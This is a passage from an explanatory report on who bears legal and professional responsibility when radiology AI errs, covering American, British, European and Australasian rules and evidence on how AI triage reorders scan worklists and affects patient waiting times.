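The parameter is not meant to set a legal standard of care, but courts have treated such disclaimers differently. In 2013 Iowa's Supreme Court refused to read an ACR technical standard as a national rule on who may perform fluoroscopy, a kind of live X-ray. But in a 2003 Arizona appeal, a concurring judge wrote that specialist bodies' guidelines help determine the standard of care, even though they do not establish it. A lawyer could still use the parameter to ask why a hospital had no governance group, or why nobody had trained the radiologist. The ACR also plans to use it in a future accreditation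 programme, which would give practices a more immediate reason to comply.

### The American Medical Association's campaign

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians of all specialties, published a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. The framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association considers it unfair to expect doctors to protect patients from AI's errors when doctors do not control much of how the tools are built and introduced.

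The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses, so a hospital that signs one in a vendor's favour might have to pay even if a court found the software at fault.

Two weeks later the AMA asked for legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes what it wants from Congress and the states:

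- Physicians would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- Developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Responsibility for injuries would fall on them and on vendors, instead of going through a malpractice claim against the physician.
- Health systems, along with insurers and vendors, would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product.

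The AMA had already taken parts of this position in an older policy, reported by Nashville Medical News. It assigned all applicable liability to whoever mandates the use of AI, and held that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for its failures. Under that policy, a developer would be liable if its software wrongly reported a scan as normal without a physician reading it.

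For AI that assists a radiologist, the protection might be narrower than it sounds. Detection software is intended for a physician who reads the whole image. If a radiologist looked only at the areas the software marked, she did not use it as intended and would presumably lose the protection. If she did read the whole image and missed a visible cancer, the patient could argue that her reading caused the harm, whatever the AI did. The protection would be more useful where AI affects a patient before any physician is involved, for example by misjudging how urgent a case is without the treating doctor's knowledge. The protection could also help a physician who could not check the information the AI used, such as incomplete laboratory results.

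Jesse Ehrenfeld, a past AMA president, told Law360 that principles from the national federation of state medical boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. The AMA preferred "shared liability". Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the federation's emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly. State medical boards license and discipline doctors but don't award damages, so the federation's principles are better evidence of what doctors are professionally accountable for than of who would lose a lawsuit.

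Court decisions so far have been mixed. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Wording that respects a physician's judgement can therefore also protect the company. But Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

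Each of these groups has an interest in where liability falls. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. The AMA lobbies for physicians, so its proposals are good evidence of what organised medicine wants, but not that physicians now have too much liability. The AMA also says that worry about liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI, which gives developers a commercial reason to take its proposals seriously.

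### Whether control justifies the blame

In *Calibrating AI Reliance* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers objected to how people blame physicians for AI errors. People tend to blame whoever appears to have been in control, and a physician appears to be when she can accept or reject the AI's advice. But she may have no good way to tell when the advice is wrong. She can rely on the AI too much by following bad advice or too little by rejecting good advice, and either mistake looks avoidable afterwards. Mock-jury studies give some support to this concern, since people have blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality when the AI had flagged it.

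The objection applies well to radiology, because the right to overrule the AI gives a radiologist little control on its own. She may not have chosen the software, set its threshold for flagging a scan or seen the data used to train it. The FDA's reasons for denying the petition also support the objection. If a radiologist can't tell a true flag from a false one without a biopsy, no one can reasonably expect her always to know which flags to ignore.

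There are still good reasons to hold the radiologist who signs the report responsible. She is often the last person to examine the image before another doctor acts on it, and she can compare it with earlier scans and the patient's symptoms. If she could avoid blame by showing that the AI had called the scan normal, she would have less reason to look carefully, particularly at the end of a long list. Her signature also gives the patient a named person to question. If the patient could sue only the developer, he might have to prove a fault inside a model that even experts struggle to explain.

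But these are reasons to hold her responsible only for what she could reasonably have seen, not for a bleed in the brain that triage software left at the bottom of the queue for four hours before she opened the scan. Ehrenfeld's own test was that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. That would usually be the radiologist for a visible fracture, the hospital for a tool running on the wrong patients, and the developer for a faulty update. Although Ehrenfeld represented physicians, the test does not always favour them.

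It is harder to apply when one party's decision makes another's mistake more likely. A hospital might introduce AI and then expect each radiologist to read 30% more scans, assuming the software saves time. A radiologist working at that pace might miss a small cancer that the AI also missed. She could have seen it, and her name is on the report, but the hospital was better placed to prevent the error because it set the pace. The AMA's November proposal would make the hospital responsible if it required the AI's use and the AI caused the harm, but in this case much of the harm came from the workload.

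## British, European and Australasian rules on who answers for AI

British hospitals already pay for many of the errors that the American Medical Association does not want its members to be liable for. Most British radiologists work for the National Health Service (NHS), and NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, are liable for their employees' negligence. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, confirms in its guidance that its indemnity schemes cover care involving AI.

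Members of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists regularly name liability as a major concern about AI, and the College points out that courts have decided few cases about failures of healthcare AI. State indemnity covers compensation, but a radiologist may still face an investigation by the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, and may have to explain a missed cancer to the patient.

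### The College's case for a national deliberation

The College responded in January 2026 to a consultation by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's regulator of medical devices. It supports AI that assists a doctor, but describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". It notes that several large British trials are exploring autonomous uses, and proposes that regulators require more evidence the more autonomous a tool is and the more it could affect patients.

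The College reports opinions on liability and possible models for it without choosing between them. Some members think that part of the responsibility will always lie with the clinician, but the College says it is unclear how this would work in practice. Others proposed models that would make the manufacturer jointly liable with either the NHS trust or the government, or solely liable when an AI tool works autonomously. None of these models lists the individual radiologist as a liable party, so any members who meant legal liability were accepting more of it than the models would assign to them.

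The models also differ in who would have a reason to prevent errors. When a manufacturer and a trust share liability, the manufacturer controls the software's design and the trust decides which scanners and patients to use it on. Bringing in the government might reassure companies and speed up adoption, but the government is further from both decisions. Making the manufacturer solely liable is simplest for the patient when no clinician has seen the scan, but it would be hard on a manufacturer whose customer ran the tool on children against its instructions.

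The College wants a "national deliberation" to settle such questions, involving industry, regulators, hospitals, clinicians, patients and civil society. It would consider different uses of AI separately, including fully autonomous ones, look at what other countries do, and cover cases where not using AI might count as malpractice. The College's main argument is that doctors who distrust the tools and fear the legal consequences will be slow to use them. That may be true, but a deliberation doesn't protect radiologists who sign AI-assisted reports in the meantime.

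### A person must evaluate every X-ray

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 (IR(ME)R) are the clearest legal obstacle to autonomous reporting in Britain. They cover X-rays, mammograms and CT scans in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own version.

IR(ME)R divides the work between four roles. A referrer requests the scan and supplies the medical information. A practitioner decides whether the benefit justifies the radiation. An operator carries out practical tasks, including "clinical evaluation", which means interpreting the information from the scan and its implications. The operator who does this needs adequate training and is responsible for the evaluation. The employer writes the procedures, decides who may act in each role, and must take steps to ensure that someone records an evaluation of each patient's exposure.

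Radiologists who read chest X-rays are therefore acting as operators, and so are radiographers trained to report them. An orthopaedic surgeon can also evaluate an X-ray of a broken wrist if the hospital has arranged for surgeons to do so. The law requires a trained and authorised person, who does not have to be a radiologist.

Software cannot replace the person responsible for clinical evaluation, according to two pieces of official guidance. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, updated in September 2024, treats interpretation software as optional equipment that can support the evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* advises that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation. The government's guidance is not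 binding, and it states that only a court could rule definitively. But the regulations define an operator as a "person" whom the employer has authorised, and it would be difficult to argue that a computer program is a person.

Triage fits easily within these rules, since an operator still evaluates every scan. Replacing one of two readers in breast screening probably does too, because one human still interprets each mammogram, although England's screening programme separately requires two readers. Autonomous reporting does not fit, because there would be no operator to hold responsible. IR(ME)R does not apply to MRI or ultrasound, which do not use ionising radiation, so any bar on autonomous reporting of those scans has to come from device regulation, professional standards or the hospital's own policy.

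IR(ME)R also gives employers duties that they cannot delegate. They must test equipment before first use and at regular intervals, and since October 2024 they have had to keep an inventory of their software, with each item's current version and installation date. If an AI tool starts to miss small brain bleeds after an update, the inventory should help the hospital identify which patients to check. In England the Care Quality Commission enforces these duties under health and safety law, so an employer can breach them even if no patient has claimed compensation.

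But a radiologist who glances at an AI draft and approves it leaves the same record of evaluation as one who studies the scan for five minutes first.

### Standards for AI-assisted reports

The Royal College of Radiologists tried to close that gap with the reporting standards it published in October 2025. The standards make a named human author responsible for checking AI content and for the final report, and they apply to everyone who reports scans, whatever their profession. The author must be registered with a British regulator, such as the General Medical Council, so a patient can name a professional when complaining about an AI-assisted report.

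The standards also require employers to train staff to use any AI they install, and forbid them from making staff work beyond their competence or without adequate rest. If a report focuses on one part of a scan, the reporter and the employer share responsibility for ensuring that someone reviews the rest. This could matter for AI that looks for a single condition. For example, a tool that measures lung nodules on a chest CT may draw attention away from the top of the liver, which appears on the same scan. A hospital that gives its radiologists time to check only the nodules would be partly responsible for a missed liver tumour.

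The British College describes its document as defining "the expected standard of care" for reporting, whereas the American College of Radiology disclaims any legal standard of care. A professional body cannot set the law, but a patient's lawyer could cite the British wording against a radiologist who signed an AI draft without checking it.

The Royal College of Radiologists' earlier consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, explains why the College wants a human to issue the report. It says radiologists take account of symptoms, blood tests and previous images, understand the limits of algorithms and "will often challenge" what AI finds. The first two are good reasons to keep a radiologist involved. The third is a claim about radiologists' behaviour, and a policy document cannot show whether they challenge AI often enough.

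### How an English court might treat an AI error

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm caused by AI. The statement is not legally binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes in *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), but judges may find it persuasive. Another law firm, Clyde & Co, examined the consequences for medicine in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

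English courts judge a doctor by the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co expect both to remain central when AI is involved. A radiologist who does not understand her tool, or does not properly oversee its output, risks being found negligent.

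A radiologist might also be criticised for not using AI. The Taskforce gives the example of one who does not use a system that is effective at finding cancerous tumours. If she has no logical reason for this, the support of like-minded colleagues might not be a sufficient defence. For now, the risk seems remote for most radiologists. Only 58% of UK departments used AI to help interpret images in 2025, and far fewer will have used any particular product, so many reputable radiologists also work without it.

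Even when a radiologist is negligent, the patient will usually claim against the trust. NHS Resolution considers this far more likely than a claim against the AI's developer. A trust also has a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible for its patients' care even if someone else provides part of it. According to Clyde & Co, a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI was defective. It could then try to recover the money from the developer, which is much easier if the contract provides for it.

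A patient's claim is hardest to win when the AI was wrong but the radiologist was reasonable to rely on it. Suppose a well-tested tool misses a very faint tumour on a CT scan, and the radiologist, reading with proper care, misses it too. The defence would argue that the claim should fail because nobody was negligent. The trust's non-delegable duty may not help the patient, who would still have to show that someone's care fell below a reasonable standard.

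The patient might then turn to product liability, which does not depend on carelessness. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written with physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co think that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot that a clinician consults might not. Much radiology AI is software that hospitals buy separately from their scanners, so it is unclear whether the Act covers it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act's definition of a product. NHS Resolution also warns that current product law may not cover delayed harm, such as when a cancer missed in screening does not come to light for years.

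Much of NHS Resolution's advice to hospitals is about keeping evidence. It recommends recording which version of a tool was in use, how staff considered its output, and why they followed or overrode it. These records would help show that a radiologist used her own judgement, but keeping them would take time. In the College's census, one radiologist complained about the time spent repeatedly explaining in reports why the stroke software was wrong.

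The indemnity covers individual staff even if they use AI in ways their hospital has not approved, as long as they were treating NHS patients as part of their job. It doesn't pay for a criminal defence if someone wilfully ignores the rules and prosecutors allege gross negligence.

### What the National Commission proposed

The College had wanted the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to lead its deliberation. The MHRA set up this independent advisory body in September 2025. The Commission's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that its members agreed unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI.

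The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Most of the recommendations concern regulation. For example, new AI models would first work under close supervision, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers.

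The Commission proposed that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility, each with distinct duties. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out which risks each will control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also recommended that the Department of Health and Social Care bring healthcare organisations together to make sure that patients can get redress when their care falls below what they could reasonably expect.

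Clearer contracts could help a radiologist indirectly. A contract might require the manufacturer to warn the hospital before each update, and the hospital to retest the tool whenever it replaces a scanner. If neither did so and the AI began to miss cancers, it would be harder to blame the radiologist. But she is not a party to the contract, and it does not limit what a patient can claim from her employer.

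Read literally, the proposal on redress covers only care that falls below a reasonable standard, for which patients can already sue. It would not obviously help a patient whose faint tumour both the AI and a careful radiologist missed.

Sarah Townley, deputy medical director of Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for failures they could not realistically control. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports her disappointment that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law. Medical Protection has a financial interest in moving liability from doctors to manufacturers, but she is right about the gap, because the Commission left the 1987 Act to others.

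The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) praised the plans for monitoring but did not mention liability, although the College had made liability one of three priorities eight months earlier. The government promised to respond formally to the Commission later.

### The European Union's two laws

The European Union has legislated further than Britain, with one law on how people oversee AI and another on who pays when a product is defective. The AI Act (2024) treats most radiology AI as "high-risk" because an outside body must assess it as a medical device before it is sold. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024) explicitly defines software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive on which Britain based its Consumer Protection Act.

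| | AI Act | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Oversees the AI if the hospital gives her that role | No new liability; national malpractice law still applies |
| Hospital | Must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, follow the instructions for use and monitor the AI | Not liable merely for using a defective product, but may be if it substantially modifies one |
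| Manufacturer | Must design the AI so that people can oversee it effectively | Must compensate people injured by a defect, even if it was not careless |
| Start | 2 August 2027 in the original Act; 2 August 2028 under a May 2026 agreement to delay | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Under the AI Act, the people assigned to oversee an AI system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A manufacturer could meet part of this duty by showing radiologists how often the tool is wrong on scans like the one they are reading. Awareness may not prevent the bias, though, and the Act does not specify how to test whether it does.

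The hospital's duties may matter more to a radiologist than the manufacturer's. If a hospital puts her in charge of overseeing a tool but doesn't train her, or gives her too many scans to check the tool's output, the hospital will have trouble showing that she had the necessary support. A hospital that provides the training and time will find it easier to argue that she should have caught an error. The Act could therefore strengthen or weaken a radiologist's defence, depending on how well her employer complies with it.

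The Act requires human oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context in which it operates. Unlike British radiation guidance, it does not require a human to read every scan, so it could allow products that report without a human reader, such as Vara's, if people supervise them in some other way.

The Product Liability Directive makes more difference to patients seeking compensation. A patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer also remains responsible for later updates under its control. The final deadline for a claim is usually ten years, but it is 25 years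 for injuries that are slow to appear, which could matter for a missed cancer.

A single missed cancer will not usually prove that the software is defective. Neither radiologists nor software find every cancer, and a tool sold as detecting 90% of them will miss one in ten even when it works as described. The patient would have a stronger case if the tool performed worse than the manufacturer stated, or if an update had made it less sensitive.

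If a defect and a radiologist's mistake both contributed to the harm, the Directive also bars the manufacturer from reducing what it owes the patient because of that mistake. In the Alabama case over heart-screening software, by contrast, the developer escaped liability because its licence left the final decision to doctors. A European manufacturer that has paid the patient may still be able to recover a share from the hospital or the radiologist under national law.

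Each member state still handles medical negligence claims under its own law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. Radiologists in Lisbon and Milan could therefore use the same software under the same AI Act but face different malpractice rules. In July 2026 the national ethics bodies of Portugal, Spain and Italy issued a joint opinion, *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), because they considered the subject urgent and important.

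### Australia, New Zealand and the multi-society statement

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) took a firm position on autonomous AI in August 2024, well over a year before the British College published its own. Its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) acknowledges that the technology promises greater speed and efficiency, but advocates keeping a "human in the loop". A press release, *AI used for treatment must have doctor oversight, says College* (2024), specifies that the human should be a specialist doctor. British radiation law is less demanding, since it accepts a trained radiographer.

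Seven months earlier, RANZCR had issued a joint statement on developing, buying and using AI with the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America, the Canadian Association of Radiologists and the European Society of Radiology. The five societies wanted to help radiologists and purchasers tell properly evaluated products from those that might not work as advertised. They also suggested ways to monitor a tool's stability and safety once it is in use, and to assess whether it might be suitable for autonomous use, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

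RANZCR could support both documents without contradiction, because a college can help define the test for autonomy and still believe that no tool should yet work alone. But the joint statement treats autonomy as something a particular tool might qualify for, while RANZCR's own paper starts from the principle that a doctor remains present. The British College is closer to the joint statement, because it demands more evidence as autonomy increases. If a trial showed that an AI was safer than radiologists at identifying normal chest X-rays, the joint statement would offer a way to assess it for use alone, but RANZCR would have to decide whether its principle allowed an exception.

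The colleges also differ on how far a radiologist should answer for the tool itself. John Slavotinek, then RANZCR's president, said that doctors "still have a responsibility" to ensure that AI tools remain safe and are robustly monitored, and that the college was asking its members to supervise AI closely (AuntMinnie, *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*). Members of the American College of Radiology objected to much the same responsibility when they thought the Harrison.ai petition would shift it to them from the regulator and manufacturers.

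The Royal College of Radiologists considers monitoring by hospitals essential, but complains that every new tool brings another monitoring system for busy clinicians to run. It wants a single national system in which a radiologist can report an error quickly and other hospitals hear about it. The radiologist would still be responsible for noticing that the AI had mislabelled the scan in front of her, but she would not have to find out on her own whether it was making the same mistake across the country.

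## AI triage and the order in which scans are read

A radiologist can't notice that AI has mislabelled a scan until they open it. If triage software leaves a scan that shows serious disease near the bottom of the worklist, the delay can harm the patient before then. The radiologist may still report the scan accurately, but hours or days later than the patient needed.

### How a flag reorders the list

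Many departments read scans in the order they arrive, except when a doctor asks for one immediately. The FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, describe how triage software changes this order:

1. The software checks each new scan for a particular condition, such as bleeding in the brain, and flags the scan if the result passes a set threshold.
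2. A flagged scan joins the list behind any other flagged scans but ahead of every unflagged one, however long those have waited.
3. An unflagged scan goes to the end of the list.
4. The radiologist works down from the top. A doctor's request for an immediate reading still comes before everything else.

Suppose one radiologist takes ten minutes to read each head CT and finishes each scan before starting the next. She starts reading patient A's scan at 9:00, and four more scans arrive over the next 24 minutes. Patient B has a small bleed that the AI misses.

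| Patient | Scan arrives | AI result | What the scan shows | Reading starts, in order of arrival | Reading starts, with triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | Not flagged | Normal | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| B | 9:01 | Not flagged | Small bleed | 9:10 | 9:40 |
| C | 9:05 | Flagged | Large bleed | 9:20 | 9:10 |
| D | 9:12 | Flagged | Normal | 9:30 | 9:20 |
| E | 9:24 | Flagged | Normal | 9:40 | 9:30 |

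Patient B was next in line and would have waited nine minutes, but triage moves patients C, D and E ahead of him and he waits 39. Those three are each read ten minutes sooner, and their combined gain equals the thirty minutes added to B's wait. Only C had a bleed, so false flags account for twenty of those minutes.

Triage changes the order in which scans are read but doesn't create any reading time. If all scans take equally long to read, the total waiting time saved for flagged patients is added to the waits of unflagged patients. The case for triage is that the patients who are seen to sooner are mostly much sicker than those who wait longer.

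An example from Thompson and colleagues shows how good that exchange can be. They modelled a busy department in which one radiologist takes ten minutes per scan, spends 80% of her time reading, and finds the disease in one scan in ten. They gave the software the average accuracy of 82 FDA-cleared triage products, so it flagged 95% of scans with the disease and 11% of those without. Triage saved the average patient with the disease about 36 minutes, compared with about two minutes in a quiet department.

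On the same assumptions, patients in the busy department would wait an average of 40 minutes without AI. With it, flagged patients would wait about 2 minutes and unflagged patients about 49. Of every twenty patients with the disease, nineteen would save 38 minutes and one would lose nine, which most people would accept if they didn't yet know which patient they would be.

The calculation assumes that the radiologist reads as fast as before, which *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) states as an assumption of this kind of model, but this may not hold. In Glasgow, three of the radiologists Steel and colleagues interviewed said the triage software slowed them down, and one estimated reading 1,400 chest X-rays a week instead of 1,500. A slowdown of that size in the FDA researchers' busy department would raise the average wait from 40 minutes to 64, and the wait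 for unflagged scans to 79.

AI triage can also delay patients when the AI has made no mistake. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulated departments with several triage tools and found that patients could wait longer if they had an urgent condition that none of the tools was designed to detect. A study that measures waiting times only for the conditions the AI detects would miss this delay.

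### Grampian's risk-sorted chest X-rays

NHS Grampian, the health board for north-east Scotland, takes at least 60,000 chest X-rays a year, about 300 of which show a lung cancer nobody knew about. According to NHS Grampian, more than six in ten of the region's lung cancer patients are among the people X-rayed without anyone suspecting cancer. These patients cannot be identified by whether the referrer marked the request "urgent", so the board decided to have AI sort every image.

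The software, Annalise Enterprise CXR, looks for 124 findings. The board introduced it in 2022 and started a rapid lung cancer pathway in May 2023. *Patient Views on the Use of AI for Chest X-Ray Assessment*, by Kyeremeh, Anderson and colleagues, describes a design in which the AI read all the images and sorted them by risk, and a small number of radiologists urgently reported the ones it had identified as possible lung cancers. The board aimed to report these within 24 hours and to provide any urgent CT scan within 72 hours. Radiologists still read all the other X-rays.

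Two consultant radiologists worked with the manufacturer to set the software's threshold. They knew that a lower threshold would have caught more cancers, but it would also have produced more false alarms than the staff could report urgently, so they chose a setting that matched the department's capacity.

The Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG), which advises the NHS in Scotland, evaluated the first 12 months. SHTG's *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025) compared 68 lung cancer patients on the new pathway with 113 from 2019:

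- Patients had their CT scan six days sooner after the X-ray report, a statistically significant difference.
- The average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, which could be due to chance.
- The share of patients whose cancer was treatable rose from 41% to 53%, which could also be due to chance.
- The new pathway cost about £275,000 more than the old one, or £3.59 per patient.

Even the six days may have little to do with the AI. The board also paid for more out-of-hours reporting, reserved 20 CT slots a week and hired a coordinator to book the scans, so patients no longer had to wait for their family doctor to request one. SHTG could not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the AI.

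SHTG also counted only patients whose X-rays the software had flagged, which leaves out those whose cancers it missed. The 2019 group was not selected this way, so it presumably included some of these harder cases. The comparison therefore makes the new pathway look better than it should.

The software flagged 82% of patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer, so the X-rays of nearly one in five stayed in the ordinary queue. Some months into the project, Cameron (2024) had reported in *Can an AI-driven decision aid reduce the time between chest X-rays* that radiologists were worried about cancer in 28 unflagged images, none of which had so far turned out to be cancer. That was reassuring about those 28 patients, but it was too early to tell how many cancers the software would miss.

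Only 1% of the flagged patients had lung cancer (a false discovery rate of 99%), so radiologists had to read about a hundred X-rays urgently for each cancer. These X-rays had to be read anyway, and each is quick to read, so the false alarms wasted relatively little time. The software flagged roughly one X-ray in eleven, so each hour saved for the average flagged patient would delay the average unflagged patient by only about six minutes. The extra out-of-hours reporting may have prevented even that delay.

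The health board gave a more positive account in a press release (NHS Grampian, 2025), which quoted the radiologist Struan Wilkie as saying that the project was finding 12% more treatable cancers and getting 95% of people to treatment 30 days sooner. SHTG had reported similar figures, but it called the increase in treatable cancers inconclusive and declined to attribute the faster treatment to AI.

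### X-rays that AI would call normal

A department can also use triage to move X-rays that look normal to the back of the queue. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested this in a silent trial, where the AI analysed real patients' images but had no effect on their care. They ran a version of the Annalise software at five NHS hospital sites for 12 months and compared its results with the radiologists' reports.

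The AI called 12,422 (20%) of 63,083 X-rays normal and the rest abnormal. It disagreed with the radiologist's report on roughly 750 of those it called normal. In 412 of these cases the disagreement was not real, because the program that sorted the written reports into normal and abnormal had mislabelled them. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle findings or lesions that overlapped with other structures.

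Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all 63,083 X-rays. The miss rate among X-rays called normal is more relevant to a patient whose scan goes to the back of the queue, and that is 0.25%, or one in 400. At these rates, a health board with 70,000 chest X-rays a year would have about 35 patients a year with a significant abnormality whose scans were placed low in the queue.

That is a low error rate, and a radiologist would still read those 35 X-rays. But the AI classified only 35% of the normal X-rays as normal, so a list sorted by its results would have four-fifths of the patients in the front group. Moving ahead of the remaining fifth would save them very little time, and for each minute the average patient in front gained, the average patient behind would wait four minutes longer.

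Software from the same manufacturer flagged about 9% of X-rays in Grampian and labelled 80% abnormal in the silent trial. Neither setting was necessarily wrong, because Grampian was looking for possible lung cancer and the trial for any abnormality. The difference shows how much the queue's order depends on people's decisions about the software. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, published triage methods have typically relied on expert judgement to choose which findings count.

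### Whether patients get answers sooner

The best evidence comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English NHS trusts, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). On randomly chosen days, the software alerted staff to suspicious chest X-rays for immediate reporting. On the other days it sent no alerts, but radiologists could still see its marks on the images. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and similar services.

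With AI alerts, the median time from X-ray to report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without alerts. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with alerts and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not include this kind of prioritisation when they introduce AI for these X-rays.

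This result makes it more likely that Grampian's gains came from the coordinator and reserved CT slots than from the order of the list. A 13-hour saving is small compared with the several weeks patients wait for everything that follows. In earlier research by members of the same team, radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and sent patients directly to a same-day CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

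Reordering scans should matter more when doctors can act on the result within minutes. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review from May 2026, cites a hospital where AI cut the median time to detect a brain bleed from 512 minutes to 19. But *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 triage studies in which the average saving for brain bleeds was only 4.3 minutes. The difference probably reflects how long scans waited before AI was introduced, since a hospital that already reads urgent head scans in fifteen minutes has little waiting time to cut. In the same 38 studies, software that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed an alert.

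Some impressive reductions in reporting time have little to do with triage. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then reported the same X-rays at least four weeks later with an AI-sorted list and AI-drafted reports. The median time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical X-rays and from 672 minutes to 64 for normal ones. Reordering a list cannot move every X-ray forward, so most of the improvement must have come from the drafting or from other differences between the sessions.

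### Whether an unflagged scan gets a less careful reading

X-rays that the software doesn't flag may be read later, and some Glasgow radiologists told Steel and colleagues that other radiologists might also read them complacently and miss cancers that the software had missed. One had found several cancers that the software hadn't, including significant lung nodules on X-rays it had classed as normal, and said, "That worries me."

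The Singapore study gives a hint of how radiologists behave when AI has classed an X-ray as normal. For these X-rays, the median time from opening the image to finalising the report fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. Much of the time saved could be typing, because the software had already drafted a normal report. Twelve seconds may be enough for an experienced radiologist to check a clear chest X-ray, but it leaves little time to search for a faint nodule behind the heart.

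Sridharan and colleagues argue that the radiologists stayed vigilant, because they removed at least one of the AI's findings from 47% of reports and in 3% they added a finding the AI had missed. The first figure shows that they checked what the AI had marked, but not how thoroughly they searched the rest of the image. The 3% would be reassuring if the AI had missed findings on about 3% of X-rays, and worrying if it had missed them on 10%. The study did not measure accuracy, so the AI's actual miss rate is unknown.

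LungIMPACT can't settle the matter either. Woznitza and colleagues had experts review X-rays on which the AI and the radiology report disagreed, but not those that both had called normal. In 33 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, both had called the X-ray normal, and the median time to diagnosis was 177 days. Some of those cancers may have been invisible on the X-ray.

The silent trial has a related limit, because its radiologists read the X-rays without the AI's influence. The AI's 31 misses were found because those radiologists had reported something that it had not. If they had first seen an AI result of "probably normal", they might have overlooked some of the same findings, particularly as most were subtle or overlapping. The trial measured how often the AI was wrong, but a department planning to use the AI would also need to know how often its radiologists would still catch the errors.

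Woznitza and colleagues also mention the risk of "vigilance fatigue", in which radiologists who see too many false flags may stop trusting the software or become less alert to X-rays it classifies as normal. In their trial, 53 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray that the AI flagged as abnormal but the person reporting judged normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found the X-ray abnormal. The investigators knew of only a few definite errors by the person reporting, so most of these judgements were probably reasonable, even though the patients had cancer.

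### Who answers for the delay

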